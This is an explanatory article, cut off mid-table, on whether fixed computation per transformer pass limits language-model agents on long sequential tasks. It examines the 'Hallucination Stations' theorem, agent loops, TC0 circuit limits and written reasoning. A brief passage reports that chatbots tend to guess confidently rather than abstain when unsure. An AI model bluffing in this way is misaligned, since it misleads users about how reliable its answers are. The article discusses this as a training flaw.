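# Does fixed computation per step limit AI systems on long sequential tasks?

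## How a language model takes a step and how an agent works through a task

A large language model is a program that continues text in small pieces called tokens, running through the same stack of calculations once for each token. An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program connects to tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and calls repeatedly until the job ends. Developers now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days. In such jobs, later work depends on earlier work. For example, a programmer who misreads an error message may spend hours fixing the wrong file. Some researchers argue that the models have a built-in limit on these jobs, because the computation available at each step does not grow with the difficulty of the job.

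The word "step" is ambiguous in this debate because people use it for things of very different sizes. A pass is one run through all the model's layers, which produces one new token. The claim about fixed computation is about passes. A turn is one cycle of an agent, in which the model reads the text so far, writes some reasoning and an action, and receives the result. A task step is one unit of the job, such as a move in a puzzle or an edit to a program.

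### One pass through the model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Modular, a company that makes software for running models, describes a typical layer as two operations: attention, which mixes information across tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token by itself. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token, usually one with a high score, and adds it to the end of the text. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses LLaMA 2-13B, an older Meta model, as a worked example. That model has vectors of 5,120 numbers, 40 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

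All the text the model can read when it produces the next token is its context. Attention is the only place in a pass where one token can affect another. In each layer the newest token produces a query, and every token in the context has a key and a value, which are further vectors that the layer computes from it. The model compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. In the notation of *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), the output for token t is

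o_t = α_t1 v_1 + α_t2 v_2 + … + α_tt v_t

where v_j is the value of token j and α_tj is the weight that token t gives it. A pronoun, for example, may put most of its weight on the name it stands for.

### What a hard question changes and what it does not

An easy question and a hard one go through the same 40 layers. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, counted the operations a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, used to process two prompts of 17 tokens each. One prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy, and the other asked for a number whose square equals four times its double minus twelve. Each took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations, as would any other 17 tokens. That is about 6.4 billion operations per token, or roughly two for each of the model's approximately three billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

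Some models vary how much computation they use per token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model with 560 billion parameters that uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of them on a given token. Each layer sends the token to a few of many small sub-networks, some of which return it unchanged, which takes no computation. The model can use more computation on tokens that need it, but only up to a maximum, so computation per step is better described as bounded than as fixed.

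The work of attention, however, grows with the context, because the model has to compare the newest token with more keys. The formulas in How To Scale Your Model give a rough estimate for LLaMA 2-13B. Everything except the comparing and summing takes about 26 billion operations per pass, whatever the context length. Comparing and summing adds about 0.8 million operations for each token in the context, or 6.7 billion at 8,192 tokens. At around 32,000 tokens, which is more than this model was built for, attention would take as many operations as everything else.

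A pass late in a long job can involve far more arithmetic than a pass at the start, because a longer context gives each layer more tokens to compare. Each layer does this extra arithmetic in parallel, and the number of layers stays the same. The longest chain of calculations in which each one needs the previous result therefore doesn't grow within a pass, because the number of layers sets its length.

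### Why tokens come one at a time

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they already exist. When it generates output, it has to finish one pass before it can begin the next, because token 101 depends on what token 100 turned out to be.

A token attends only to tokens before it, so its keys and values stay the same when new text arrives after it. The software can therefore store them in a KV cache (for "keys and values") instead of running the whole text through the model again for every new token. How To Scale Your Model explains that, with the cache, the feed-forward work to write n tokens grows with n and the attention work with n². Without it, the feed-forward work would grow with n² and the attention work with n³.

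The drawback of the KV cache is that it takes up memory. For LLaMA 2-13B, the cache for one 8,192-token text takes 6.7 gigabytes, compared with 26 for the parameters. The hardware has to read both from memory on every pass. With eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, this alone takes about five milliseconds, which limits the model to at most about 200 tokens a second for a single user.

The KV cache only partly allows a model to continue a line of thought from one pass to the next without writing anything down. When a new token reaches layer 12, attention can use the earlier tokens' representations as they entered layer 12, but not as they were by layer 40. Only the chosen token gets from the top layer back to the bottom. A model that needs a longer chain of calculation than its layers allow must therefore write intermediate results as text, and many models now write out reasoning before they answer,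 using one pass per token.

### The agent loop

The program around the model can be simple. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small coding agent called Ark whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. The program sends the context to the model, which outputs a brief thought and a request for a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs the tests. The program runs the tool, records the output and calls the model again, until the model outputs a request to finish or the program reaches a maximum number of rounds. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the text it receives must include anything it needs from earlier rounds.

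*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) calls one round of this loop a turn, which consists of one model call with its reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) instead uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, even if it includes hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose an online shop has a bug that leaves one product off every catalogue page. An agent might fix it in five turns. The sizes in the table are invented, but they add up as they would in most agents.

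| Turn | What the model asks for or writes | What comes back | Context at the start (tokens) | Tokens written | Tokens returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One test fails: 9 products on a page, 10 expected | 3,000 | 60 | 250 |
| 2 | Open the catalogue file | The text of the file | 3,310 | 40 | 900 |
| 3 | Change one line | Confirmation of the edit | 4,250 | 200 | 30 |
| 4 | Run the tests again | All tests pass | 4,480 | 40 | 120 |
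| 5 | Report the fix to the user | Nothing; the loop ends | 4,640 | 60 | 0 |

The first 3,000 tokens are the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the bug report. The model made 400 passes, one for each token it wrote, over five turns. The only task step was the edit in turn 3. The model used the other turns to find out what to change and whether the change had worked. Developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar session that takes four turns because the model edits the file and reruns the tests in the same turn.

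Each turn starts with everything from the turns before it. In Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, the rule is

C_t = C_0 + Σ (o_j + r_j), summed over every turn j before t

where C_t is the context at turn t, C_0 is the text present at the outset, o_j is what the model wrote in turn j and r_j is the result that came back. Because the program only ever adds to the end, the old context survives word for word as the beginning of the new one. Bolin describes this as deliberate: it lets the provider reuse earlier computation from one call to the next.

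Agents vary in what they send to the model. Ark sends only its four most recent rounds, with a short summary of the files it has read and the searches it has made. Codex sends the model's written reasoning back in encrypted form, while Kumar's accounting assumes that this reasoning is dropped after each turn. Every model also has a context window, which is a limit on the total number of tokens it can read and write in one call. When a run nears that limit, many agents replace the older text with a summary.

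Real runs are longer than the one in the table. Kumar analysed 600 published runs by coding agents and found that the median run took between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the model and the agent software. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a 31-turn run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a bug in an astronomy library. The model began with a plan, and by turn 10 it was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the bug. It ran the tests at turn 23, ran them again and cleaned up its files at turn 28, and wrote a summary at turn 31. Across 500 such tasks, the model used about a third of its turns to make and refine the fix, and nearly as many to explore the code.

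### What makes a task long

A long task may be one that takes many tokens, many turns or many hours of human work. The number of tokens produced is the number of passes, so it is the relevant measure for an argument about computation. The number of turns is how often the agent acted and saw what happened. Human time is how long a person would take to do the same task, regardless of the agent's speed.

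These lengths do not always increase together in practice. In Kumar's sample, the pairing of model and software that took the most turns got the smallest results back from its tools (a median of 118 tokens), and the pairing that took the fewest turns got the largest (a median of 286). Bai and colleagues compared the number of tokens, both read and written, that agents used on 500 bug fixes with developers' estimates of how long each fix would take a person. The two rankings agreed only loosely (Kendall's tau was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Of the fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average fix estimated at over an hour. An estimate in human hours therefore cannot substitute for a measure of computation, at least for a single task.

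Human time is nevertheless the usual measure for comparing agents. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of test results, a two-hour task is one that takes a human expert about two hours, and agents that succeed at it typically finish several times faster. The time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures how much serial human labour the agent can replace, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone.

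A job can be big without being serial. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could do them at the same time. Its example of a task that does count as long is debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

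### The argument for a limit

The case against long sequential work by language models combines claims that different people make for different reasons. Set out in order, it runs:

1. Each pass does a bounded amount of computation.
2. Long sequential tasks need more computation than one pass can give.
3. Making up the difference with more passes lengthens the context and raises the cost.
4. Errors accumulate on the way.
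5. Retrieval does not change this.

Therefore long-horizon work, meaning work that takes many dependent task steps, is limited.

Sikka and Sikka estimate that a model performs about N² × d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of its vectors. If a task needs more operations than this, they argue, the model can get it right only by accident. Their simplest example is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n. There are n^k such strings, a number that soon exceeds N² × d. They expect models that write out reasoning to fail as well, because each pass has the same limit and the number of reasoning tokens allowed is far too small for many complex tasks.

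In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent whose model decides what to do next at every turn must process the whole history each time, and that its context grows with the number of turns times the average output. They also point out that each decision is a draw from a probability distribution. As long as the chance of a correct decision is below one, the chance of a run with no mistakes falls as the run gets longer, and a better model only slows the decline. They propose writing the loop in ordinary code and calling the model only where the task needs judgment. Their criticism therefore applies to one way of building agents, not to language models in general.

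Retrieval-augmented generation means searching an outside store, such as a company's documents, and placing the passages found in the model's context. The passages arrive as more tokens, which go through the same layers as any others, so according to the premise about retrieval, the model gains information but no extra computation to use it. This premise is a response to the objection that an agent can look information up instead of carrying it all along.

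The premises are independent, so each needs its own evidence. A model could do very little computation in each pass and never make a mistake, or it could make mistakes constantly and cost almost nothing to run. What "limited" means in the conclusion also depends on which premise is decisive. If it is the bound on computation, "limited" means that the task is impossible and no budget would help. If it is cost, "limited" means that the task is unaffordable, which depends on prices and on what the finished job is worth. If it is errors, "limited" means that the agent is unreliable because it sometimes finishes the task, but not often enough to be depended on.

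## Are some tasks beyond a model because each step does limited work?

If the limit on work per pass were decisive, some tasks would be impossible for a language model no matter how much total computation it used. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued along these lines in a March 2024 interview. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the reasoning in language models "very, very primitive" because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". He said the computation behind an answer is the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer, whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer. People, by contrast, spend longer on harder problems. He compared the models to what psychologists call System 1, the automatic thinking of an experienced driver, and said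 they lacked System 2, the deliberate planning a chess player needs against a strong opponent.

Only the first of the two factors in LeCun's formula is constant. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers does at least a thousand times the work of one that writes ten. LeCun knew this, and part of his complaint was about inefficiency. A model can search for a good answer by writing out many candidates and keeping the best, but he thought it far more efficient to improve an abstract representation of the answer and then put it into words. He expected systems that plan to look "extremely different" from models that produce one token after another. The reasoning models that followed, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, still produce one token after another, but they write out their reasoning before answering, so the amount of computation can vary from question to question. LeCun's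 argument suggests that language models are inefficient, but it does not identify a task they cannot do.

### The theorem in *Hallucination Stations*

In *Hallucination Stations*, a paper from July 2025, Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka tried to prove that some tasks are beyond a model because each step does limited work. They derive their limit of N² × d operations from attention. For a prompt of N tokens and vectors of length d, the number of operations attention needs grows as N² × d + N × d². They drop the second term because N is usually much larger than d, now that some models accept a million tokens or more.

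Sikka and Sikka's theorem concerns a prompt of N tokens that contains a task of size n, where n is smaller than N. It states that if the task has complexity O(n³) or higher, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". Strictly, O(n³) means that the work grows no faster than the cube of n, but they use the notation for tasks that need at least that much work.

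The proof rests on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, it states that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. If one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another as the input length n increases, as n³ does compared with n², then at least one yes-or-no problem is solvable within the larger limit but not the smaller one.

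The usual proof constructs such a problem using a program D. D takes the text of another program as input, simulates that program running on that same text for as long as the smaller limit allows, and outputs the opposite answer. Simulation has some overhead, so D needs the larger limit. Suppose a program P always gave the same answers as D within the smaller limit. If D received P's text, it would simulate P to the end and output the opposite of P's answer. P and D would then disagree on that input, so P cannot exist.

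The theorem guarantees that hard problems exist, but it does not show which everyday problems are hard. Showing that a problem is hard requires a proof that every possible method for solving it is slow, and such proofs are rare. Sikka and Sikka give matrix multiplication as an example of a cubic task because the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. But in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose number of operations grows only as about n^2.81, and others have since found faster ones. Sikka and Sikka also cite a cubic algorithm for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, but that does not rule out a faster one.

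The formula N² × d also underestimates how many operations a model performs, which makes the limit look tighter than it is. The vectors of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct have 3,072 numbers, so for a 17-token prompt the formula gives about 890,000 operations. Sikka and Sikka measured 109 billion, more than 120,000 times as many. The formula ignores the number of layers and, more importantly, the N × d² term, which accounts for most of the operations when prompts are short.

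### One pass or the whole run

N² × d is meant to be the amount of computation needed to process the prompt once, which produces the first new token, but the theorem's conclusion covers the entire response. A user called hwayne made this objection on the programming forum Lobsters, adding that a processor also does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle, and nobody concludes from this that processors cannot sort a list.

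The arithmetic for a whole run is simple. In the notation of *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), it is

total operations = T × C_forward

where T is the number of tokens and C_forward is the cost of one pass. (C_forward itself rises as the context grows, so the true total is somewhat higher.) Nothing in the prompt fixes T. The model stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a limit that the developer or user has set. To apply the time hierarchy theorem to a response, one has to compare the task with this total. The popular version of the argument makes the same slip. In the Financial Express column *The ceiling problem*, for instance, the premise is that a model performs "a finite amount of computation for each response". That is true of every response that ends, but it does not mean that the amount is the same for all of them.

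Sikka and Sikka anticipate part of this objection when they express doubts about reasoning models, though they leave a more rigorous analysis to later work. The bound on each pass would still matter if a single reasoning step needed more computation than a pass can do, but a model can usually split such a step into smaller ones, since any algorithm is a sequence of elementary operations. The shortage of reasoning tokens is a better argument, but it concerns the size of the token budget, so how much it rules out depends on the task and on how many tokens someone will pay for.

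Their example of listing every string of k tokens shows the difference. With two possible tokens and k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, which a model could write out in roughly 10,000 passes. With k = 60, there are more than 10^18, and no person or computer could print the list in a reasonable time either. They also claim that a model cannot say how many strings there are, but counting them doesn't require listing them, because n possible tokens give n^k strings.

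A model needs enough memory as well as enough passes to solve every decidable problem, meaning every problem that some program can always answer correctly. hwayne's claim that enough passes will eventually solve any such problem therefore goes too far. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) analyses a fixed model together with the software that chooses what it reads at each pass. If the software replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up, the system has a constant amount of memory, however long it runs. A window of a million tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold less than two megabytes of information. If the software instead adds each new token to the end of a queue and moves the window along it, memory can grow in proportion to the input. If the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete, meaning that it can compute anything a computer can, given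 unlimited time and storage.

Cui and colleagues note that this last result holds for any model. That also makes it weak, because it would hold even for a model that never wrote a useful program. The result refutes the claim that an agent with tools cannot do the computation, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular model will write the right program.

### Multiplying two matrices

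Matrix multiplication is a good test because Sikka and Sikka chose it themselves. To multiply two n by n tables of numbers, the schoolbook method combines each row of the first with each column of the second by multiplying their entries in pairs and adding up the n products. The result has n² entries, so the method takes n³ multiplications and almost as many additions.

Suppose the entries are single digits and each takes one token. The two matrices then fill 2n² tokens of the prompt, so N is at least 2n². By the paper's formula, the model can do at least (2n²)² × d = 4n⁴ × d operations, while the task needs about 2n³. For n = 100 and d = 3,072, the model can do at least 1.2 trillion operations, and the task needs about two million. The ratio of available to required operations is at least 2 × n × d, which grows with the size of the matrices. The theorem goes wrong here because it measures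 the task by n and the model by N, as if the two were about the same size.

A model with enough operations to multiply two n × n matrices won't necessarily do the right ones. Training would have to produce weights that select the correct row and column and add up the products exactly. One pass also can't output the whole matrix product, because it produces one token and the product has n² entries. If the model writes no intermediate steps, it needs at least n² passes, and in each it has to do n multiplications and add the results internally.

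With written working, the model writes out every multiplication and a running total. If each step takes ten tokens, the job takes about 10n³ passes. The third option is to write a short program that reads the matrices from a file and multiplies them. Writing the program might take 60 tokens, whatever n is.

| n | Multiplications needed | Passes, entries written directly | Passes, all working written out | Passes, calling code |
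|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 60 |
| 100 | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 million | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million | 10 billion | 60 |

At 200 tokens a second, writing out the multiplication of two n × n matrices takes 50 seconds for n = 10, 14 hours for n = 100 and about a year and a half for n = 1,000. A million-token context window would fill up at around n = 46. An ordinary laptop can multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in about a second. If the matrices were in the prompt instead of a file, the model would have to copy them into the program, adding 20,000 tokens for n = 100, which is still only 1/500 of the tokens needed to write out the working.

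Sikka and Sikka say that a model will fail at matrix multiplication once the dimensions exceed its vocabulary size. It is not clear why vocabulary size should matter. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each matrix would have more than a billion entries, too many for the model to take as input.

### Does a task that is too large produce a wrong answer?

If a task needs more work than the model will do, the model cannot compute the answer, but it can still report that the task would take too long, write a program, or do part of the job and continue later. Reporting the problem takes very little computation, and it is often easy to tell that a task is too large. For example, working out 2^60 is enough to show that the list of strings will not fit.

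A model that can decline to answer may still guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in a hard exam, who sometimes guess when they are unsure instead of admitting it. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* reports that these OpenAI researchers also reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The article adds that popular chatbots hardly ever do. That is a fair criticism of how developers train chatbots, but it has nothing to do with a bound on computation.

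Sikka and Sikka also count a right answer as a hallucination if the model didn't do enough computation to derive it. So even if the theorem were sound, it would not imply that the answers are wrong. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, and one that recognises a familiar problem may be right far more often.

Complexity classes are a poor guide to which problems are hard for models. They describe how the work grows in the worst case, and a typical case may be much easier. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five open models twelve classic problems on lists of 10 to 100 items, with no tools. They ranked the problems by worst-case complexity and by the number of tokens the models wrote. The two rankings were barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.008 and 0.213, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sorting takes about n log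 n operations, while subset sum, the task of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet on lists of 80 items, one model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at subset sum. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting takes more tokens because the model has to write out a long answer in which mistakes can spread, while it can often find a subset after trying a few promising candidates.

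The result counts against using a task's complexity class to predict whether a model will fail at it, though a correlation across only twelve problems is a rough measure. The cases tested may also have been easy, so the result doesn't mean that the models solved hard cases with less computation than those cases require.

### Checking an answer

Sikka and Sikka also argue that if a task needs n³ operations, checking a solution generally needs at least as many, so an agent that checks another's work will fail where the first one did. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and back to the start. Confirming by brute force that a route is the shortest requires comparing it with (n − 1)!/2 routes for n cities, or about 6 × 10^16 for 20 cities.

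Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. The general claim that checking is as hard as solving is therefore wrong, and hwayne also objected to it. For example, you can check that a route with 20 legs is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up the 20 distances. *Automation and Validation* (2025) makes the same point about AI, arguing that a system that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if there is a way to find the 10% it gets wrong, and that checking often takes far less computation than solving.

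Matrix multiplication is a counterexample, because checking a product can take far fewer operations than computing it. A method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s checks whether C is the product of A and B. It multiplies B by a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. For 100-by-100 matrices, each trial takes about 60,000 operations, against two million for the full product. If C is wrong, each trial has at least a 50% chance of detecting the error, so ten trials miss it less than once in a thousand.

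The salesperson example is stronger, because confirming that no shorter route exists is much harder than measuring one route. Still, an exact method from 1962 avoids checking every route by building the best route from the best partial routes. For 20 cities it needs roughly 420 million operations, which takes a computer a few seconds. The work still grows exponentially with the number of cities, and for large enough maps no known method can guarantee the shortest route in a reasonable time. People and conventional software face the same difficulty.

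### What remains of the limit

Vishal Sikka has since described the result more narrowly than the theorem states it. He told Wired that there was "no way" language models could be reliable, but he also said, as Futurism reported, that the paper is about a "pure LLM" and that developers can build components around a model that overcome its limits. The theorem explicitly covers agents, which usually have such components. The paper's discussion is also less strict than the theorem, since it accepts that several models working together can do more than one. At a summit in India in February 2026, Sikka called AI "astonishingly effective" when people use it properly. According to The New Indian Express' *Current LLM architecture is unsustainable, says Vishal Sikka*, he described a friend who had worked alone with an AI coding tool to rebuild in 14 days a public service platform that had originally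 taken 15 engineers nine months.

Some tasks are beyond a pure model that answers immediately. The clearest cases are short prompts that specify long computations. Near the end of their paper, Sikka and Sikka mention a prompt that tells the model to carry out more operations than it will perform in responding. Another example is a 100-token program with the question of whether it will print "yes" after 10^15 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct does about 6 × 10^11 operations on a prompt of that length. Some programs have shortcuts, but by the time hierarchy theorem, no general method is much faster than running the program. The model might guess correctly, but it could not be right about all such programs.

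Writing out the steps would not help much here, because at one token per step and 200 tokens a second it would take about 160,000 years. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish in 12 days, and an agent could start that job with a single command. The bound therefore applies to answers that a model gives without intermediate steps or tools. For those answers, the number of layers is often a tighter constraint than the total amount of arithmetic, because it limits how many operations can follow one another. Theorists use a class of problems called TC0 to describe what a model can compute in a single pass.

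## Problems that must be solved in order, and what written reasoning adds

Two computations can involve the same amount of work but differ in how much of it can happen at once. Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but with enough processors you can add the numbers in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on, and have the answer after 20 rounds. Serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. This method has a serial depth of 20.

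*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, you can fill in many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so you have to work through a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles together may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. The hypothesis is that many important problems resemble the hard puzzle, so progress on them requires more serial computation. Sudoku is only an illustration, because an ordinary puzzle has a fixed size, and on larger grids, where Sudoku is NP-complete, the amount of searching may be a bigger obstacle than the order of the steps.

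### What fits into one pass

Theorists study serial depth using circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth is the time the circuit would take on unlimited hardware.

TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates can have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With majority gates, these circuits can add up a list of any length in a constant number of levels, so even the 20 rounds of addition are unnecessary.

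P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. It contains all of TC0. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it using very little memory, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit on given inputs. Working through the gates in order is easy, but nobody knows a general way to skip ahead to the output.

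Nearly all large language models are transformers, built from the attention and feed-forward layers described earlier. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline how such proofs work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. For each operation in a layer, one builds a small circuit that does the same thing. Most operations involve only a few numbers, but attention also has to average over all n tokens, and its circuit uses majority gates to do this. Each of these circuits has constant depth, so the circuit for a stack of 40 layers does too, and a longer prompt makes it wider but no deeper.

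Merrill and Sabharwal see this limit as a tradeoff for running the calculations for all the tokens in parallel, which lets developers train transformers on enormous amounts of text. Any other architecture that is as easy to parallelise will probably have a similar limit.

The proof assumes that the number of bits in each stored number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits, or a small multiple of that. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that if the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, one pass stays within AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. No AC0 circuit can tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. Extra precision would not help much, because *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 limit to levels of precision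 far beyond what is practical.

These theorems describe what happens as the input grows without limit, but a real model has a finite context window. We therefore can't use them to predict the input length at which a particular 40-layer model will start to fail.

### Is TC0 really smaller than P?

If TC0 and P are the same class, the theorem does not rule out any problem in P. Most theorists believe that P is larger, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial only if it lies outside TC, a class that allows the depth to grow slowly, as a power of the logarithm of n. They therefore need the stronger assumption that some problems in P lie outside TC, which is also unproved.

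Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026. To prove that the two differ, someone would have to show that some problem in P requires more gates than any fixed power of n when solved by constant-depth circuits. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls lower bounds of this kind for TC0 a central open problem.

AI systems have since produced proofs on several related questions. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and does not settle P versus NP itself. A day later, OpenAI published a proof about matrix multiplication that also contains a new lower bound for general circuits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*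 reports that, according to two researchers who analysed the proof, checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. The new bound is still far below what separating TC0 from P would require, although that separation concerns only shallow circuits.

So the question still appears to be open in early December 2026. But long-standing expert belief is weaker evidence than it used to be. OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced that one of their models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about the hardness of certain search problems. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, and researchers are organising an independent review of both results. Even if TC0 did equal P, one pass might still be useless for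 long serial problems in practice, because the shallow circuits could be far too large to build.

### Shuffling five cards

Tracking five cards, A to E, through a series of shuffles shows what one pass has to do and how writing makes it easier. The task is to find the final order of the cards. Each shuffle is a rule that lists which old position fills each new one. For example, the rule 2 3 1 4 5 puts the second card first, the third card second and the first card third, and leaves the other two in place.

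| Shuffle | Rule | Deck afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 2 | 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 3 | 5 1 2 3 4 | A B C D E |
| 4 | 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |

A model that writes down the order of the deck after every shuffle only has to apply one rule to the latest line each time, so its work per shuffle doesn't grow with the number of shuffles.

A model that answers in one pass has to combine the rules internally, which it can do by merging neighbouring rules. Shuffles 1 and 2 together amount to the rule 2 3 4 5 1, and shuffles 3 and 4 amount to 1 5 2 3 4. Applying the second merged rule to the result of the first gives B A C D E again. Merging in pairs takes two rounds for four shuffles, ten for 1,000 and 20 for a million. Because the number of rounds keeps growing, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length if TC0 is smaller than a class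 called NC1, as theorists believe. Counting how often each rule occurs wouldn't work, because the order of the shuffles matters. Memorising the answers would be impractical, since five cards have 120 possible orders and there are about 6 × 10^20 sequences of ten shuffles.

But the growth is very slow, so a 40-layer model might have enough depth for any sequence of shuffles that fits in its context window, if training led it to the pairwise method. The theorem rules out a perfect method for all lengths but has little bearing on a few hundred shuffles. The task isn't inherently serial under Liu and colleagues' stricter definition.

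Rule 110 is a harder case. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and computes each cell in the next row from the cell's old value and those of its two neighbours, so the rule has only eight cases. Yet predicting a cell many rows later is P-complete, so no general shortcut exists unless everything in P has one. A 40-layer model that had to predict row 1,000 in one pass would need to advance 25 rows per layer. A lookup table for 25 rows would have to cover every pattern of 51 cells, which is more than 2 × 10^15 entries. If the model instead writes out every row, and each row has 1,000 cells, it needs about a million tokens, but each token takes only a trivial calculation.

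Li and colleagues tested the card problem by training small transformers on it from scratch. Without written reasoning, the models mostly got about 20% of answers right, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the intermediate orders solved the task. Because the intermediate orders also give models extra information to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict them without being able to read them as input. Those models did much worse than the ones that wrote, particularly when they had few layers. Shallow models could do addition modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel, on sequences of reasonable length without writing.

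The written-reasoning tests differed from ordinary use. To save computation, the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens and measured how often a model predicted all the tokens correctly. This shows that the model can carry out every step. The test is still demanding, because one wrong token counts as a failure.

### How much writing is enough?

Written reasoning adds depth because each token carries a result from the model's last layer back to its first. A 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore run a chain of up to 40,000 layers. Liu and colleagues calculate that a 96-layer model can process an existing text of 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps, but needs 3,145,728 steps to write a text of that length.

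Li and colleagues turned this idea into a proof. In their construction, each token the model writes is the output of one gate in a circuit. To produce the next token, attention fetches the values of that gate's two inputs from the text so far, and the feed-forward network applies AND, OR or NOT. A transformer that writes T tokens can therefore evaluate a circuit with T gates, however deep it is. The circuit's wiring is built into the model, so the construction needs a different model for each input length.

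For written reasoning to help, its tokens have to carry intermediate results. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jason Wei and others in which models that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered at once. The dots gave the models more passes but did not feed any intermediate result back to the first layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, used a single model for all input lengths. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To determine which symbol is at a given place on the tape, the model uses attention to find the machine's last visit there. The tokens record every change to the tape, so the model needs no other memory. Merrill and Sabharwal note that Guhao Feng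 and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that written reasoning lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without it.

The power of a transformer depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Finding which of two symbols is more common |
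| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC0 | No known gain |
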